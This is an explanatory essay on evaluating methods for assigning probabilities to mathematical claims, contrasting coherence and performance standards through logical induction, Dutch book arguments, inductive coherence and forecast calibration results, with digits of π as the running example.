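# How to evaluate logical induction and other methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims

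## What are the two standards, and why do they come apart for mathematics?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement when logic or computation already determines whether it is true, but the reasoner has not worked out the answer. A mathematician who calls a conjecture "probably true" is logically uncertain, and so is a programmer who guesses what a program will print before running it. Standard probability theory doesn't readily account for such guesses because it describes a reasoner who may not know facts about the physical world but has already drawn every logical consequence of what they do know.

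The statistician I. J. Good recognized this gap in 1950, and many people have since proposed ways to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises those probabilities over time, while a slow deductive process releases proved theorems.

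A method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims can do well by one standard and badly by another. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution", and instead list things a good reasoner should do. Some concern how beliefs fit together. For example, if two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. Others concern results, such as that about 30% of the statements given a probability of 30% should turn out to be true.

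### A digit of π that nobody has computed

The 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π (10¹⁰⁰ is a one followed by a hundred zeros) is far too distant to compute. The record, according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*, is 314 trillion digits, which the technology outlet StorageReview computed on a single server in 110 days. Most people asked for the probability that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7 would say 10%, since there are ten digits and no reason to favor any of them. Garrabrant and colleagues also want probabilities of about 10% for late digits, provided that there is no quick way to guess them. But the definition of π fixes the digit, so the true probability that it is a 7 is either 0 or 1. The 10% describes the reasoner's ignorance, which enough calculation would remove without any new observation of the world.

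The statistician Leonard Savage observed, in a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking took up in 1967, that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Garrabrant and colleagues show why. Let φ be the statement "the digit is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from arithmetic, so the implication "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" holds. By the laws of probability, whenever A implies B, the probability of A is at most the probability of B. So φ must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to "not φ" gives φ a probability of 0. Either way, a reasoner who obeys every law of probability cannot assign φ the 10% that seems sensible for an unknown digit.

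Famous conjectures are in the same position. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their 2016 paper with the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, which mathematicians believed on good evidence without a proof. ČT24 (2026) reported in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis was already true in 2016, so the proof changed only what people knew.

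### Prior, estimator, calibration and Brier score

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner holds before taking a piece of evidence into account. A reasoner who gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1 has a prior of 0.1 for 7. If the reasoner then learns that the digit is odd, it divides 0.1 by 0.5, the total for the five odd digits, and gets a new probability of 0.2 for 7. Statisticians call this step conditioning, and a Bayesian reasoner revises every belief this way.

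An estimator is an algorithm that takes data and returns a guess about some quantity. For example, one could estimate the chance that a digit of pi is 7 by counting the sevens among the known decimals, which requires no prior. MathWorld's *Pi Digits* lists 99,800 sevens in the first million decimals, so this estimator returns 0.0998.

Probabilities are calibrated if about a fraction p of the statements given probability p are true. Someone who assigned 10% to "this digit is a 7" for each of the first million decimal digits of pi would be very nearly calibrated, because 9.98% of those digits are 7s.

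The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth value, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast that the digit is a 7 scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it is a 7 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 otherwise.

Calibration alone is a fairly weak requirement. A forecaster who calculates each digit and then gives a probability of 0 or 1 is perfectly calibrated, but the person who answers 10% a million times comes very close. The Brier score distinguishes them, averaging 0 for the first and about 0.09 for the second.

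### Coherence, performance and two kinds of guarantee

The coherence standard is based on how well a method's beliefs agree with the laws of probability and with the logical relations between statements, either at each time or in the limit. The traditional argument for it is that an incoherent reasoner is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the reasoner considers individually fair but that together lose money whatever happens. The performance standard is based on what one can prove or measure about a method's errors, losses or gains.

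A reasoner can do well on one standard and badly on the other. Suppose a reasoner gives 91% to "it is a 9" at every decimal place and 1% to each of the other nine digits. These probabilities add up to 100% and are coherent. But only about a tenth of the first million decimals are nines, so the forecasts for 9 have an average Brier score of about 0.75, three times as bad as answering 50% every time. Now suppose another reasoner gives each digit 10% but gives 60% to "the digit is odd", although its probabilities for the five odd digits add up to only 50%. This reasoner is incoherent, and a bookmaker could profit from it, but its accuracy suffers only slightly. About half of the decimals are odd, so the 60% forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for forecasts of 50%.

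If the digits came from a lottery machine, a defender of coherence could say that 91% for nines is a legitimate but unlucky prior, which evidence will correct, and that the mistake about odd digits is easy to fix. That defense is harder to make for π, because strict coherence, by the derivation above, requires a probability of 0 or 1 for every digit. Forecasts of 10% and 91% both break that rule, so until somebody has computed the digit, strict coherence gives no reason to prefer the sensible forecaster to the one who favors nines. Comparing their scores does provide a reason. Defenders of coherence have responded by weakening the requirement, for instance by enforcing only the logical relations that the reasoner has already proved.

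Under the performance standard, a guarantee about errors may or may not depend on the reasoner's prior. A prior-relative guarantee holds if the world is drawn from that prior, and every Bayesian automatically has one. Gelman (2026), in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, notes that Bayesian inferences are perfectly calibrated when one averages over the model that produced them, and calls such results trivial. The reasoner who expects nines has this guarantee too, because a forecast of 91% is exactly right in worlds where 91% of digits are nines. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025), an essay against treating Bayesian reasoning as the ideal for all reasoning, makes the same point by saying that every Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, including one who is horribly wrong.

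The essay illustrates this with a programmer who writes software to estimate a physical constant. The programmer fixes the constant at a known value, simulates experiments, and finds that the program's "95%" intervals contain the value about 1% of the time. Most people would suspect a bug. The Bayesian check instead draws a new value of the constant from the prior for each simulated experiment. Correctly computed intervals will pass this check even if they nearly always miss the value an engineer cares about.

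An unconditional guarantee holds whether or not the reasoner's prior is right. The table compares three people who each give one fixed answer to "this digit is a 7" at every place.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score if all ten digits are equally likely | Average over the first million decimals of π | Worst average on any sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.0898 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
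| 0% | 0.10 | 0.0998 | 1 |

The figure of 0.09 is prior-relative, for a reasoner whose prior treats the digits as equally likely. It agrees well with the decimals checked so far, but nobody can yet guarantee that it holds for the rest of π. Mathematicians suspect that π is normal, which means that every block of digits occurs with its expected long-run frequency, but they have no proof (Eurasia Review, *Pi*, 2026). A decimal can go on forever without repeating and still not be normal. For example, 0.10100100010000…, which has one more zero after each successive 1, never contains a 7.

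The worst-case figures are unconditional, but they show that an unconditional guarantee is not always worth having. A forecaster who cared only about the worst case would answer 50% every time and do nearly three times as badly on the real digits as someone who answers 10%. In the discussion below the post, Gelman says he has no interest in this kind of worst-case analysis. More useful unconditional guarantees limit a method's regret, which is how much more it loses than the best of some class of alternatives.

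Mathematics gives a further reason to look beyond prior-relative guarantees, which average a forecaster's performance over different possible worlds. When a coin is tossed, either outcome could have been the real one. But only one value for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is consistent with arithmetic, so an average over all ten values mostly reflects how the forecaster would do in situations that cannot arise.

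### What "Bayesian" and "frequentist" can mean

Many writers call something like the coherence standard "Bayesian" and something like the performance standard "frequentist". Gelman (2014) discusses the statistician Larry Wasserman's version of this contrast. Wasserman defines Bayesian inference as the analysis of subjective beliefs, without guarantees about frequencies, and frequentist inference as the search for procedures that have such guarantees, without any claim to represent someone's beliefs. Gelman thought this way of defining the terms was too restrictive, and it does combine at least three matters that are better kept separate.

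One disagreement is about what a probability is. Frequentists define it as a long-run frequency in a repeatable experiment, and Bayesians define it as a degree of belief. The two definitions seem to differ most for single events. A commenter on Gelman's 2026 post asked what a frequentist could say about the chance that the next crewed flight around the moon brings everyone home alive. Another replied that the frequentist would collect comparable past events, fit a model to them and apply it to the flight. The first commenter wondered whether choosing the comparable events was any less subjective than choosing a prior. The choice is easier for the chance that an unknown digit of π has a particular value, because the known digits are an obvious comparison class. They suggest about 10%, which most people would also give as their degree of belief, so the disagreement hardly affects the number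 in this case.

Whether a good method must output probabilities at all is a separate dispute. A strict Bayesian represents beliefs as a probability distribution and revises them by conditioning. Frequentist statisticians also accept a single best guess, or an interval with a stated success rate.

An evaluator must also choose which worlds to use when assessing performance. They can average over the reasoner's own prior or some other distribution, test the method at one plausible value of the unknown quantity, or require a property that holds for every possible value. Gelman counts all of these as frequentist evaluation. He follows the statistician Donald Rubin, and regards Bayesian statistics as a framework for producing inferences and frequentist statistics as a framework for evaluating them, so one person can use both on the same problem.

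Gelman adds that evaluation involves choices, as inference does. For example, unbiasedness is a common goal for estimates but makes no sense as a goal for probabilistic predictions. In mathematics, an evaluator must also choose which statements to score. Someone who scored the 10% forecaster only at places where the digit is a 7 would record 0.81 every time. Choosing those places in advance requires computing the digits, so anyone who offers an unconditional guarantee about mathematical forecasts must specify how much computing power the person choosing the statements may use.

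### Is logical induction frequentist?

*On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* (Filan and Garriga-Alonso, 2023) is a debate between two AI safety researchers on the discussion site LessWrong. In it, Filan says that logical induction looks more frequentist than Bayesian, as do bounded rational inductive agents, a related theory of decision-making with limited computation. Filan's reason is that both methods make a large number of "experts" compete, without requiring the experts to be rational by any theory fixed in advance.

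A commenter found this confusing, having always understood that Bayesians locate probability in the mind and frequentists locate it in the world. On that understanding, logical induction looks subjectivist. The commenter reasoned that nothing is more deterministic than logic (a calculator returns 2 for 1 + 1 every time), so a frequentist should allow logical statements only the probabilities 0 and 1.

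A commenter in the same thread granted that each statement is either true or false, but an estimator can still output any number. A predictor that outputs numbers between 0 and 1 can be treated as an estimator of truth values and scored by its mean squared error, which is its average Brier score. The commenter also granted that logical induction owes a lot to Bayesian ideas, because it aims at numbers that are as consistent with one another as possible. On this account, logical induction is frequentist because people study its unconditional properties rather than properties that assume a prior is true. The commenter was still reluctant to call it decidedly frequentist.

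The commenter and the replier were answering different questions, and each had a reasonable case. Logical induction does look subjectivist as an account of what probability means, because the 10% it assigns to a digit of π having a given value is not the frequency of anything that happens at that digit. Its output also has a Bayesian form. The case for calling it frequentist rests on how its inventors assess it. They ask whether any efficiently computable betting strategy could make unlimited profits against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount, and they answer without assuming that mathematical truths were drawn from a prior.

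Anyone can write down a prior that treats the digits of π as equally likely and compute an average from it, as in the first column of scores above. We learn little from that average about the one sequence of digits that exists, but the reply goes too far when it says that properties assuming a true prior are unavailable here because the prior probability of a logical statement is just 0 or 1.

From here on, "frequentist" describes only evaluations of a method. An evaluation is frequentist if it does not assume that the reasoner's prior is right, and Bayesian if it does. "Coherence" means that the reasoner's beliefs agree with one another, under any interpretation of probability.

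## What does coherence demand of a reasoner who has not done all the deductions?

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman worked out what it means for probabilities over the sentences of a mathematical theory to be coherent. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what computer programs do. Garrabrant and colleagues give Gaifman's three conditions as follows:

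- If the theory proves a sentence, the sentence has probability 1.
- If the theory refutes a sentence, the sentence has probability 0.
- If the theory proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their two probabilities.

The other familiar rules follow from these. A sentence and its negation exclude each other and one of them must hold, so their probabilities add up to 1. If A implies B, then A and "not B" exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and A cannot be more probable than B.

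Gaifman also showed that any coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of consistent ways to settle every sentence. Kurt Gödel had proved that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, leaves some sentences neither provable nor refutable, so there are many such ways. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure about undecidable sentences, but must be certain about every sentence the axioms settle, however long the proof.

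### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) defended the laws of probability by considering bets. Suppose a reasoner who assigns a probability of 10% to a statement will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If this reasoner assigns only 90% to a theorem, a bookmaker can buy a ticket on the theorem for 90 cents and is sure to collect $1.

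A reasoner who breaks the addition rule can also be made to lose money. Suppose the reasoner gives 10% to "the digit is a 7", 10% to "the digit is an 8" and 15% to "the digit is a 7 or an 8". A bookmaker buys the combined ticket from the reasoner for 15 cents and sells the reasoner the other two for 20 cents in total. If the digit is a 7 or an 8, the bookmaker collects $1 and pays out $1. Otherwise no ticket pays. The bookmaker gains 5 cents either way, without needing to know anything about the digit.

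Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, explain why this kind of argument is needed. Long-run averages justify using probability in physics, where systems have very many parts, but many forecasts concern events that occur only once. Mathematical conjectures are similar. Hosni and Landes also repeat Émile Borel's observation that one can reasonably be uncertain how a coin landed if nobody has looked at it. Likewise, one can reasonably bet on a mathematical statement even though it already has a truth value.

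The difficulty is deciding what "whatever happens" covers. Hosni and Landes define probabilities for propositional logic, which deals with simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". A set of bets is a Dutch book if it loses money under every assignment of truth values to the simple statements. If "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is one of the simple statements, then a price of 10 cents is coherent, because the statement is true under some assignments and false under others. Adding the axioms of arithmetic rules out every assignment that gives this statement the wrong truth value.

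Now suppose a bookmaker has computed the 87,653rd digit, which takes a modern computer very little time. If it is a 7, the bookmaker buys a ticket from the reasoner for 10 cents and collects $1. If it is anything else, the bookmaker sells the reasoner a ticket for 10 cents and never has to pay. Either way the reasoner is certain to lose money, because arithmetic permits no other outcome, so this is a Dutch book by de Finetti's definition. As the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. To be safe, the reasoner must know every logical consequence of the axioms, a condition philosophers call logical omniscience.

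A bookmaker who had peeked at Borel's coin would also be certain to win, but nobody would call the other bettor irrational, since the coin could have landed the other way. The strict Dutch book argument treats ignorance of a digit differently, even though in both cases the loser only had less information than the bookmaker. The reasoner with the 15% ticket made a different kind of mistake, because its own prices conflicted with each other, and anyone could have noticed this without calculating a digit. A useful version of coherence for limited reasoners should forbid the 15% ticket and allow the 10% one.

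### Why no program can be fully coherent

With enough time, a program can compute any particular digit of π, but no amount of time would make it omniscient about arithmetic as a whole. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic, even with unlimited time for each answer.

Their proof shows that such a program could be used to build another program that settles every sentence of arithmetic consistently, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. The new program goes through the sentences in a fixed order and at each step keeps either the sentence or its negation, choosing one that has a positive probability in combination with everything kept so far. At least one of the two must qualify, and computing the probabilities more and more precisely will eventually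 reveal one that does. The kept sentences never contradict each other or the axioms, because a contradictory collection would have probability 0.

### Four proposals for a weaker requirement

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker condition of coherence that a limited reasoner could meet. Good also thought that the method for refining beliefs should be computable. But a weaker condition allows more assignments of probability. Full coherence allows only one probability for a claim about a digit of π, while a weaker condition may allow many, so the reasoner needs some other reason to choose among them.

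Ian Hacking's 1967 paper, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, responds to Savage's complaint about the cost of computing a remote digit. Hacking applied the laws of probability only to the logical facts a person knows. A theorem must have probability 1 once the person knows it is a theorem, and an implication constrains the person's beliefs once they know it holds. This handles the two tickets well. The reasoner knows that "a 7 or an 8" combines two exclusive cases, so a price of 15 cents is a mistake, but it doesn't know the digit, so 10 cents is allowed.

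Mathematicians often suspect relationships they haven't proved, and Hacking's proposal doesn't cover these. Suppose two programs have given the same output on each of the first thousand inputs, but nobody has proved that they always agree. A sensible person would give similar probabilities to "the first program outputs 1 on the next input" and "the second program outputs 1 on the next input". Hacking's rule doesn't require this, because the two statements have no known logical relation. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same general objection, that relaxing a law until a proof is found leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

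Savage, also writing in 1967, asked for more than consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Savage with two requirements. The first is that probabilities should match the rate at which similar claims are true, which gives the 10% for a digit of π. The second is that the theory should account for the time and effort that thinking takes. These requirements describe well what a method should achieve, but they don't supply a method. The second is especially awkward because working out how long a question is worth thinking about also takes time. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* meets the first requirement but doesn't attempt the second.

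Eells criticized Hacking's solution but, like Hacking, wanted a weaker Dutch book condition, hoping that a reasoner who is hard to exploit in practice would also reason well. The idea is promising, but proving theorems about it requires specifying how much the bookmaker may compute. If there is no limit, the reasoner must be omniscient again, and if the bookmaker can compute almost nothing, nearly any set of beliefs will pass. Garrabrant and colleagues later limited the bookmaker to strategies that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number.

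Philosophers are still working on this problem. Mercier and colleagues write that they are unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logic. They suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned both A and that A implies B should be certain of B. This requirement resembles Hacking's proposal and gives equally little guidance about logical relationships that the reasoner only suspects.

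### Coherence in the limit

Another approach is to let the reasoner be incoherent today as long as its beliefs approach coherence over time. Such a method is a program that takes a day number and a sentence and returns a probability. It is coherent in the limit if the probability of each sentence converges over time and the limits satisfy Gaifman's conditions. In 2012 Abram Demski published an algorithm with this property, and logical inductors have it too.

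Mercier and colleagues use a simple construction to show why the goal is achievable. It goes through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. No program can carry this out directly, because a search that has found no refutation so far may still find one later. But a program can accept a sentence provisionally and revise that choice when it finds a refutation. It revises its choice for each sentence only finitely many times. The final probabilities are all 0 or 1, which are of little use to a Bayesian, who can't revise them, so Mercier and colleagues average several such assignments to get values in between.

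They nevertheless consider a method of this kind "wholly unsatisfying". On any given day, the user has no idea how close the current probability is to its final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on limits when they treat a large sample as if it were infinite, but they usually know something about how quickly the error shrinks, and there is no such rate here.

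A method can eventually get every theorem right without ever making a useful prediction. Consider a program that gives every sentence probability 0, searches through all possible proofs, and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. Every theorem eventually gets 1, and every refutable sentence stays at 0. Before it finds a proof either way, the program gives 0 to both "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is not a 7". One of them is true, so the average Brier score for the pair is 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 from answering 50% to both.

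This program isn't strictly coherent even in the limit, because it leaves an undecidable sentence and its negation both at 0 forever, although their probabilities should add up to 1. An easy fix is to use Demski's algorithm for the final values, but give arbitrary probabilities to any statement about a computation's output until the computation has finished. The repaired program is fully coherent in the limit, but it still doesn't help anyone predict what a computation will do before running it.

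Demski's own approach also constrained probabilities at finite times, requiring the program to give probability 1 by stage n to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that this doesn't help, because a theorem's probability can still be arbitrary until n reaches the length of its shortest proof.

### Inductive coherence

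*Inductive Coherence* proposes a stronger requirement, which tests the program on sequences of statements. The sequences have to be efficiently computable, so that a program can write down the nth statement in time polynomial in n, but the proofs can be far too long to find by day n. The test looks at the probability of the nth statement on day n. An inductively coherent method has to satisfy three requirements:

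- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each statement in an efficiently computable sequence provably implies the next, the probability of the nth statement on day n converges.
- If three efficiently computable sequences are such that, for every n, the theory proves that exactly one of the three nth statements is true, then the sum of their probabilities on day n approaches 1. The theory doesn't have to prove which one it is.

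The last requirement is the most important because it can force a reasoner to give theorems high probability before finding their proofs. If one of the three sequences is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems and the other two contain only contradictions, the theory proves that exactly one of the three nth statements is true. The three probabilities must add up to nearly 1, and the contradictions contribute nearly nothing, so the probability of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1. The program that waits for a proof fails this test when the proofs get long quickly, because on day n it still gives the nth theorem a probability of 0.

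*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant 2015), which contains an early version of the definition, gives a good example. Let the nth statement be "no proof of length up to n derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic". Each statement can be proved by checking all the proofs up to that length, but the number of proofs grows exponentially with n. Coherence in the limit ensures only that each statement eventually gets probability 1, perhaps long after day n. Inductive coherence requires the method to learn the pattern and assign the statements high probability before the checking is finished.

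Similar arguments show that provably equivalent statements get nearly equal probabilities, and that in a sequence of mutually exclusive statements, the probability of the nth statement on day n approaches 0. An inductively coherent method is also coherent in the limit, because a single sentence repeated forever is an efficiently computable sequence. Applied to such sequences, the second requirement ensures that the sentence's probability converges, and the other two yield Gaifman's conditions.

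*Inductive Coherence* proves that a computable method can meet this definition by giving one, based on Demski's algorithm. On day n, the program generates 2ⁿ random strings of bits and runs each as a program for 2ⁿ steps, treating the output as a list of claims. It goes through the lists in order and keeps each one unless it finds a proof of length up to 2ⁿ, or similarly short evidence, that the new claims conflict with those it has kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up among the kept claims. If a short program generates a sequence of theorems, that program is likely to appear among the random strings, and its true claims survive the check once the inconsistent lists before them have been thrown out. The method is far too slow to use in practice.

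Inductive coherence still doesn't guarantee the sensible answer for π. The statement "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7" is quick to write down, but all known methods of computing the digit take time that grows exponentially with n. For large n, an inductively coherent method must give the ten possible digits probabilities that add up to nearly 100% on day n, but they don't have to be equal. The forecaster from the previous section who gives 91% to nines also meets the requirement on the sum.

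*Inductive Coherence* acknowledges this limitation. Several of its authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and had separately found algorithms that do learn such frequencies. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* summarized that year's work by saying that they could get either property but had trouble getting both at once. Logical inductors later achieved both.

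### The Sawin and Demski result

The obstacles so far concern finite times, but even a reasoner with endless time cannot satisfy every reasonable demand. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved this in a July 2013 report, written after a MIRI workshop. Their result involves three properties besides a weak form of coherence.

One requirement is computable approximability, which means that some program's probabilities converge to the reasoner's final beliefs. Another is non-dogmatism, under which the reasoner never becomes certain that a statement is true or false unless there is a proof. The Bayesian reason for non-dogmatism, given by Marcus Hutter and colleagues in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), is that no amount of evidence can raise a probability of 0.

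A Π₁ statement has the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where one can check ψ(x) for any particular x by calculation. If the statement is true, a Gaifman inductive reasoner's confidence in it approaches 100% as the reasoner checks more and more values of x. This sounds like a minimal requirement for learning from experience.

According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Sawin and Demski showed that a computable method that comes to believe true Π₁ statements and is coherent in certain plausible ways must assign arbitrarily low final probabilities to some short true Π₂ statements. A Π₂ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", such as "for every number there is a larger prime".

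A self-referential statement shows why the properties clash. Let M be the program whose probabilities approach the reasoner's final beliefs. A standard technique of Gödel's produces a statement φ that is provably equivalent to "for every k, there is a day after day k on which M gives φ a probability below 1/k". This is a Π₂ statement.

Suppose φ is false. Then for some k, M gives φ a probability of at least 1/k on every day after day k. This is a true Π₁ statement, since each day can be checked by running M, so by Gaifman inductivity the statement's final probability is 1. The statement implies that φ is false, so by coherence the final probability of φ is 0. But that contradicts the assumption that M's probability for φ stays at or above 1/k after day k. So φ is true, which means that for every k, M's probability for φ is below 1/k on some day after day k. Since the probabilities converge,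 they converge to 0, and the reasoner ends up certain that φ is false even though it is true.

Non-dogmatism, read strictly, conflicts with Gaifman inductivity even if the reasoner need not be computable. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is a true Π₁ statement, because it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can't prove it, so a non-dogmatic reasoner who relies only on those axioms must keep some doubt, while a Gaifman inductive one must become certain. Hutter and colleagues found a similar conflict between non-dogmatism and a stronger relative of Gaifman inductivity, and avoided it by weakening non-dogmatism. The argument about φ is more troubling, because it applies even if we require only that true statements never end up with probability 0.

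That stronger relative, the Gaifman condition, requires the probability of "some x satisfies ψ" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers satisfies ψ, however complicated ψ is. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent reasoner who meets this condition must give every true statement of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Simple existence claims are provable if they are true, and the condition then determines the probability of each more complicated statement from the probabilities of its instances. No program can approximate these probabilities, even in the limit, because arithmetical truth would then be definable within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

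### Which coherence goals can a program pursue?

A method has to give up either the Gaifman condition or computable approximation. The probabilities that Hutter and colleagues define satisfy the condition, but no program can approximate them. Garrabrant and colleagues instead give up the condition. This affects only true Π₁ statements that the axioms can't prove, because coherence in the limit already gives provable ones a final probability of 1. A method can still do well on the individual cases of the unprovable statements. In the discussion of Garrabrant's post, Demski at first worried that the early form of inductive coherence would conflict with the 2013 result. The reply was that the probability assigned on day n to "there is no contradiction in proofs up to length n" must approach 1 as n grows, while the probability of "there is no contradiction at all" can stay below 1.

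*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows a further problem with learning by Bayesian conditioning on proofs. If a computable probability distribution treats each new proof as evidence in a certain natural way, someone who chooses the order of the proofs can push the probability of many sentences up and down as often as they like, so that it never settles. *An Untrollable Mathematician* avoids this with a distribution based on a process that picks sentences as true one at a time. Every undecided sentence and its negation always have some fixed minimum chance of being picked next, so nobody can drive the sentence's probability arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. However, on any particular day the distribution satisfies only the constraints of propositional logic, and it becomes fully coherent only in the limit.

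The table applies each goal to the statement "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7" on day n, when n is large and nobody has computed the digit.

| Goal | Can a program achieve it? | What it requires for the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Full coherence every day | No | A probability of 0 or 1, whichever is correct |
| Propositional coherence every day | Yes | The statement and its negation add up to 100% |
| Coherence in the limit | Yes | Nothing yet |
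| Inductive coherence | Yes | The ten possible digits add up to nearly 100% |
| Coherence in the limit with Gaifman inductivity | No | Nothing yet |

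## What can be guaranteed without assuming that a prior is right?

Inductive coherence still allows a forecaster to give every decimal digit of π a 91% probability of being a nine. Finding fault with this forecaster requires comparing its probabilities with the actual digits, and calibration is the simplest comparison. Statisticians have worked out what a forecaster can prove about its own calibration, mostly using weather forecasts as the example. What it can prove depends heavily on whether the proof may use the forecaster's prior.

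### A coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster who gives a probability each evening that it will rain the next day. The forecaster has a prior over all possible weather histories and conditions it on the weather so far. An inspector selects some of the days, such as those with a forecast near 30% or those that follow a rainy day. In deciding whether to select a day, the inspector may use anything known the evening before, but not that day's weather, because they could then select only the dry days.

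Dawid proved that if the selection goes on forever, the fraction of rainy days among the selected days and the average forecast for those days get arbitrarily close. This happens with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own prior.

The proof treats each forecast error as the result of a fair bet. Rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecast is what the forecaster expects this number to be on average, so the forecaster expects an average error of zero each day, whatever has happened before. Dawid divides the nth selected error by n and sums the results. The variance of a single error is at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum is at most 1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A sum of fair bets with bounded variance converges to a finite value with probability 1, and Dawid's sum can converge only if the average selected error approaches zero.

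Every probability in this argument comes from the forecaster's own prior, so the guarantee holds only relative to that prior. The reasoner who gives 91% probability to nines has the same guarantee. If this reasoner treats the digits as independent, then even after learning a million decimals it will still be certain that 91% of the rest are nines.

Dawid found the theorem troubling. Suppose that over many days, 80% of the maximum temperatures have been above the forecaster's median forecast. A sensible person would start forecasting higher temperatures. But a coherent forecaster's probabilities already take the whole record into account, so changing them because of that record means abandoning the prior. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own prior like forecasting software and replace it when it stops working. He admitted that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it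 will work better.

In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is only a mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent. Kadane also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit, and that nobody could write down a prior that anticipates every future discovery. This is a reasonable defense of coherence, but it means accepting that coherence doesn't make forecasts accurate.

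### An adversary that defeats every deterministic forecaster

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster would be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, but he didn't rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no such forecaster exists. Oakes imagined weather that responds to the forecast. Whenever the forecast is x, it rains with probability f(x), which never equals x. The frequency of rain on those days then approaches f(x) instead of x.

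Dawid's comment on Oakes's paper gave a simpler adversary that uses no randomness. Each day, the adversary looks at the forecast and makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The average forecast is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points, both on the days with forecasts below 50% and on the remaining days. This works against any deterministic forecaster, coherent or not.

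If the forecaster is a computer program, the adversary can be one too, since it only has to run the forecaster and do the opposite. As Vovk (2006) notes in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, the resulting sequence is computable, so a different program could predict it perfectly.

Some mathematical statements, unlike the weather, depend on what a forecasting program outputs. For each n, Gödel's technique from the previous section produces a statement that is provably equivalent to "on day n, the program gives this statement a probability below one half". The statement is true if the program gives it 30% and false if the program gives it 70%. A forecaster that assigns probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic must therefore forecast some sentences whose truth values go against its forecasts, just as the outcomes chosen by Dawid's adversary do.

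*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) argues that such failures are also common. Belot imagines two players who take turns extending a sequence of 0s and 1s, each adding as many digits as they like. On each turn, the second player can imitate Dawid's adversary for long enough to spoil the forecaster's calibration again, so the forecaster is miscalibrated on the resulting sequence whatever the first player does. Topologists call a property typical if the second player can always force it in this way. So a Bayesian is certain of being calibrated but is miscalibrated on typical sequences. However, this sense of "typical" is a poor guide to mathematical facts. Typical decimals in this sense are not normal, but mathematicians expect π to be normal.

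### Randomizing the forecast

Dawid's adversary needs to see the forecast before choosing the outcome. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who picks each forecast partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the first technical report.

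Hart's proof first supposes that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including the probability of rain it implies each day. The forecaster can then announce that probability, rounded to one of N permitted values, and will be nearly calibrated. In reality the forecaster doesn't know the strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers any game with finitely many moves in which the players may randomize. If a player has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent, the theorem provides a single randomized strategy that does equally well against all of them.

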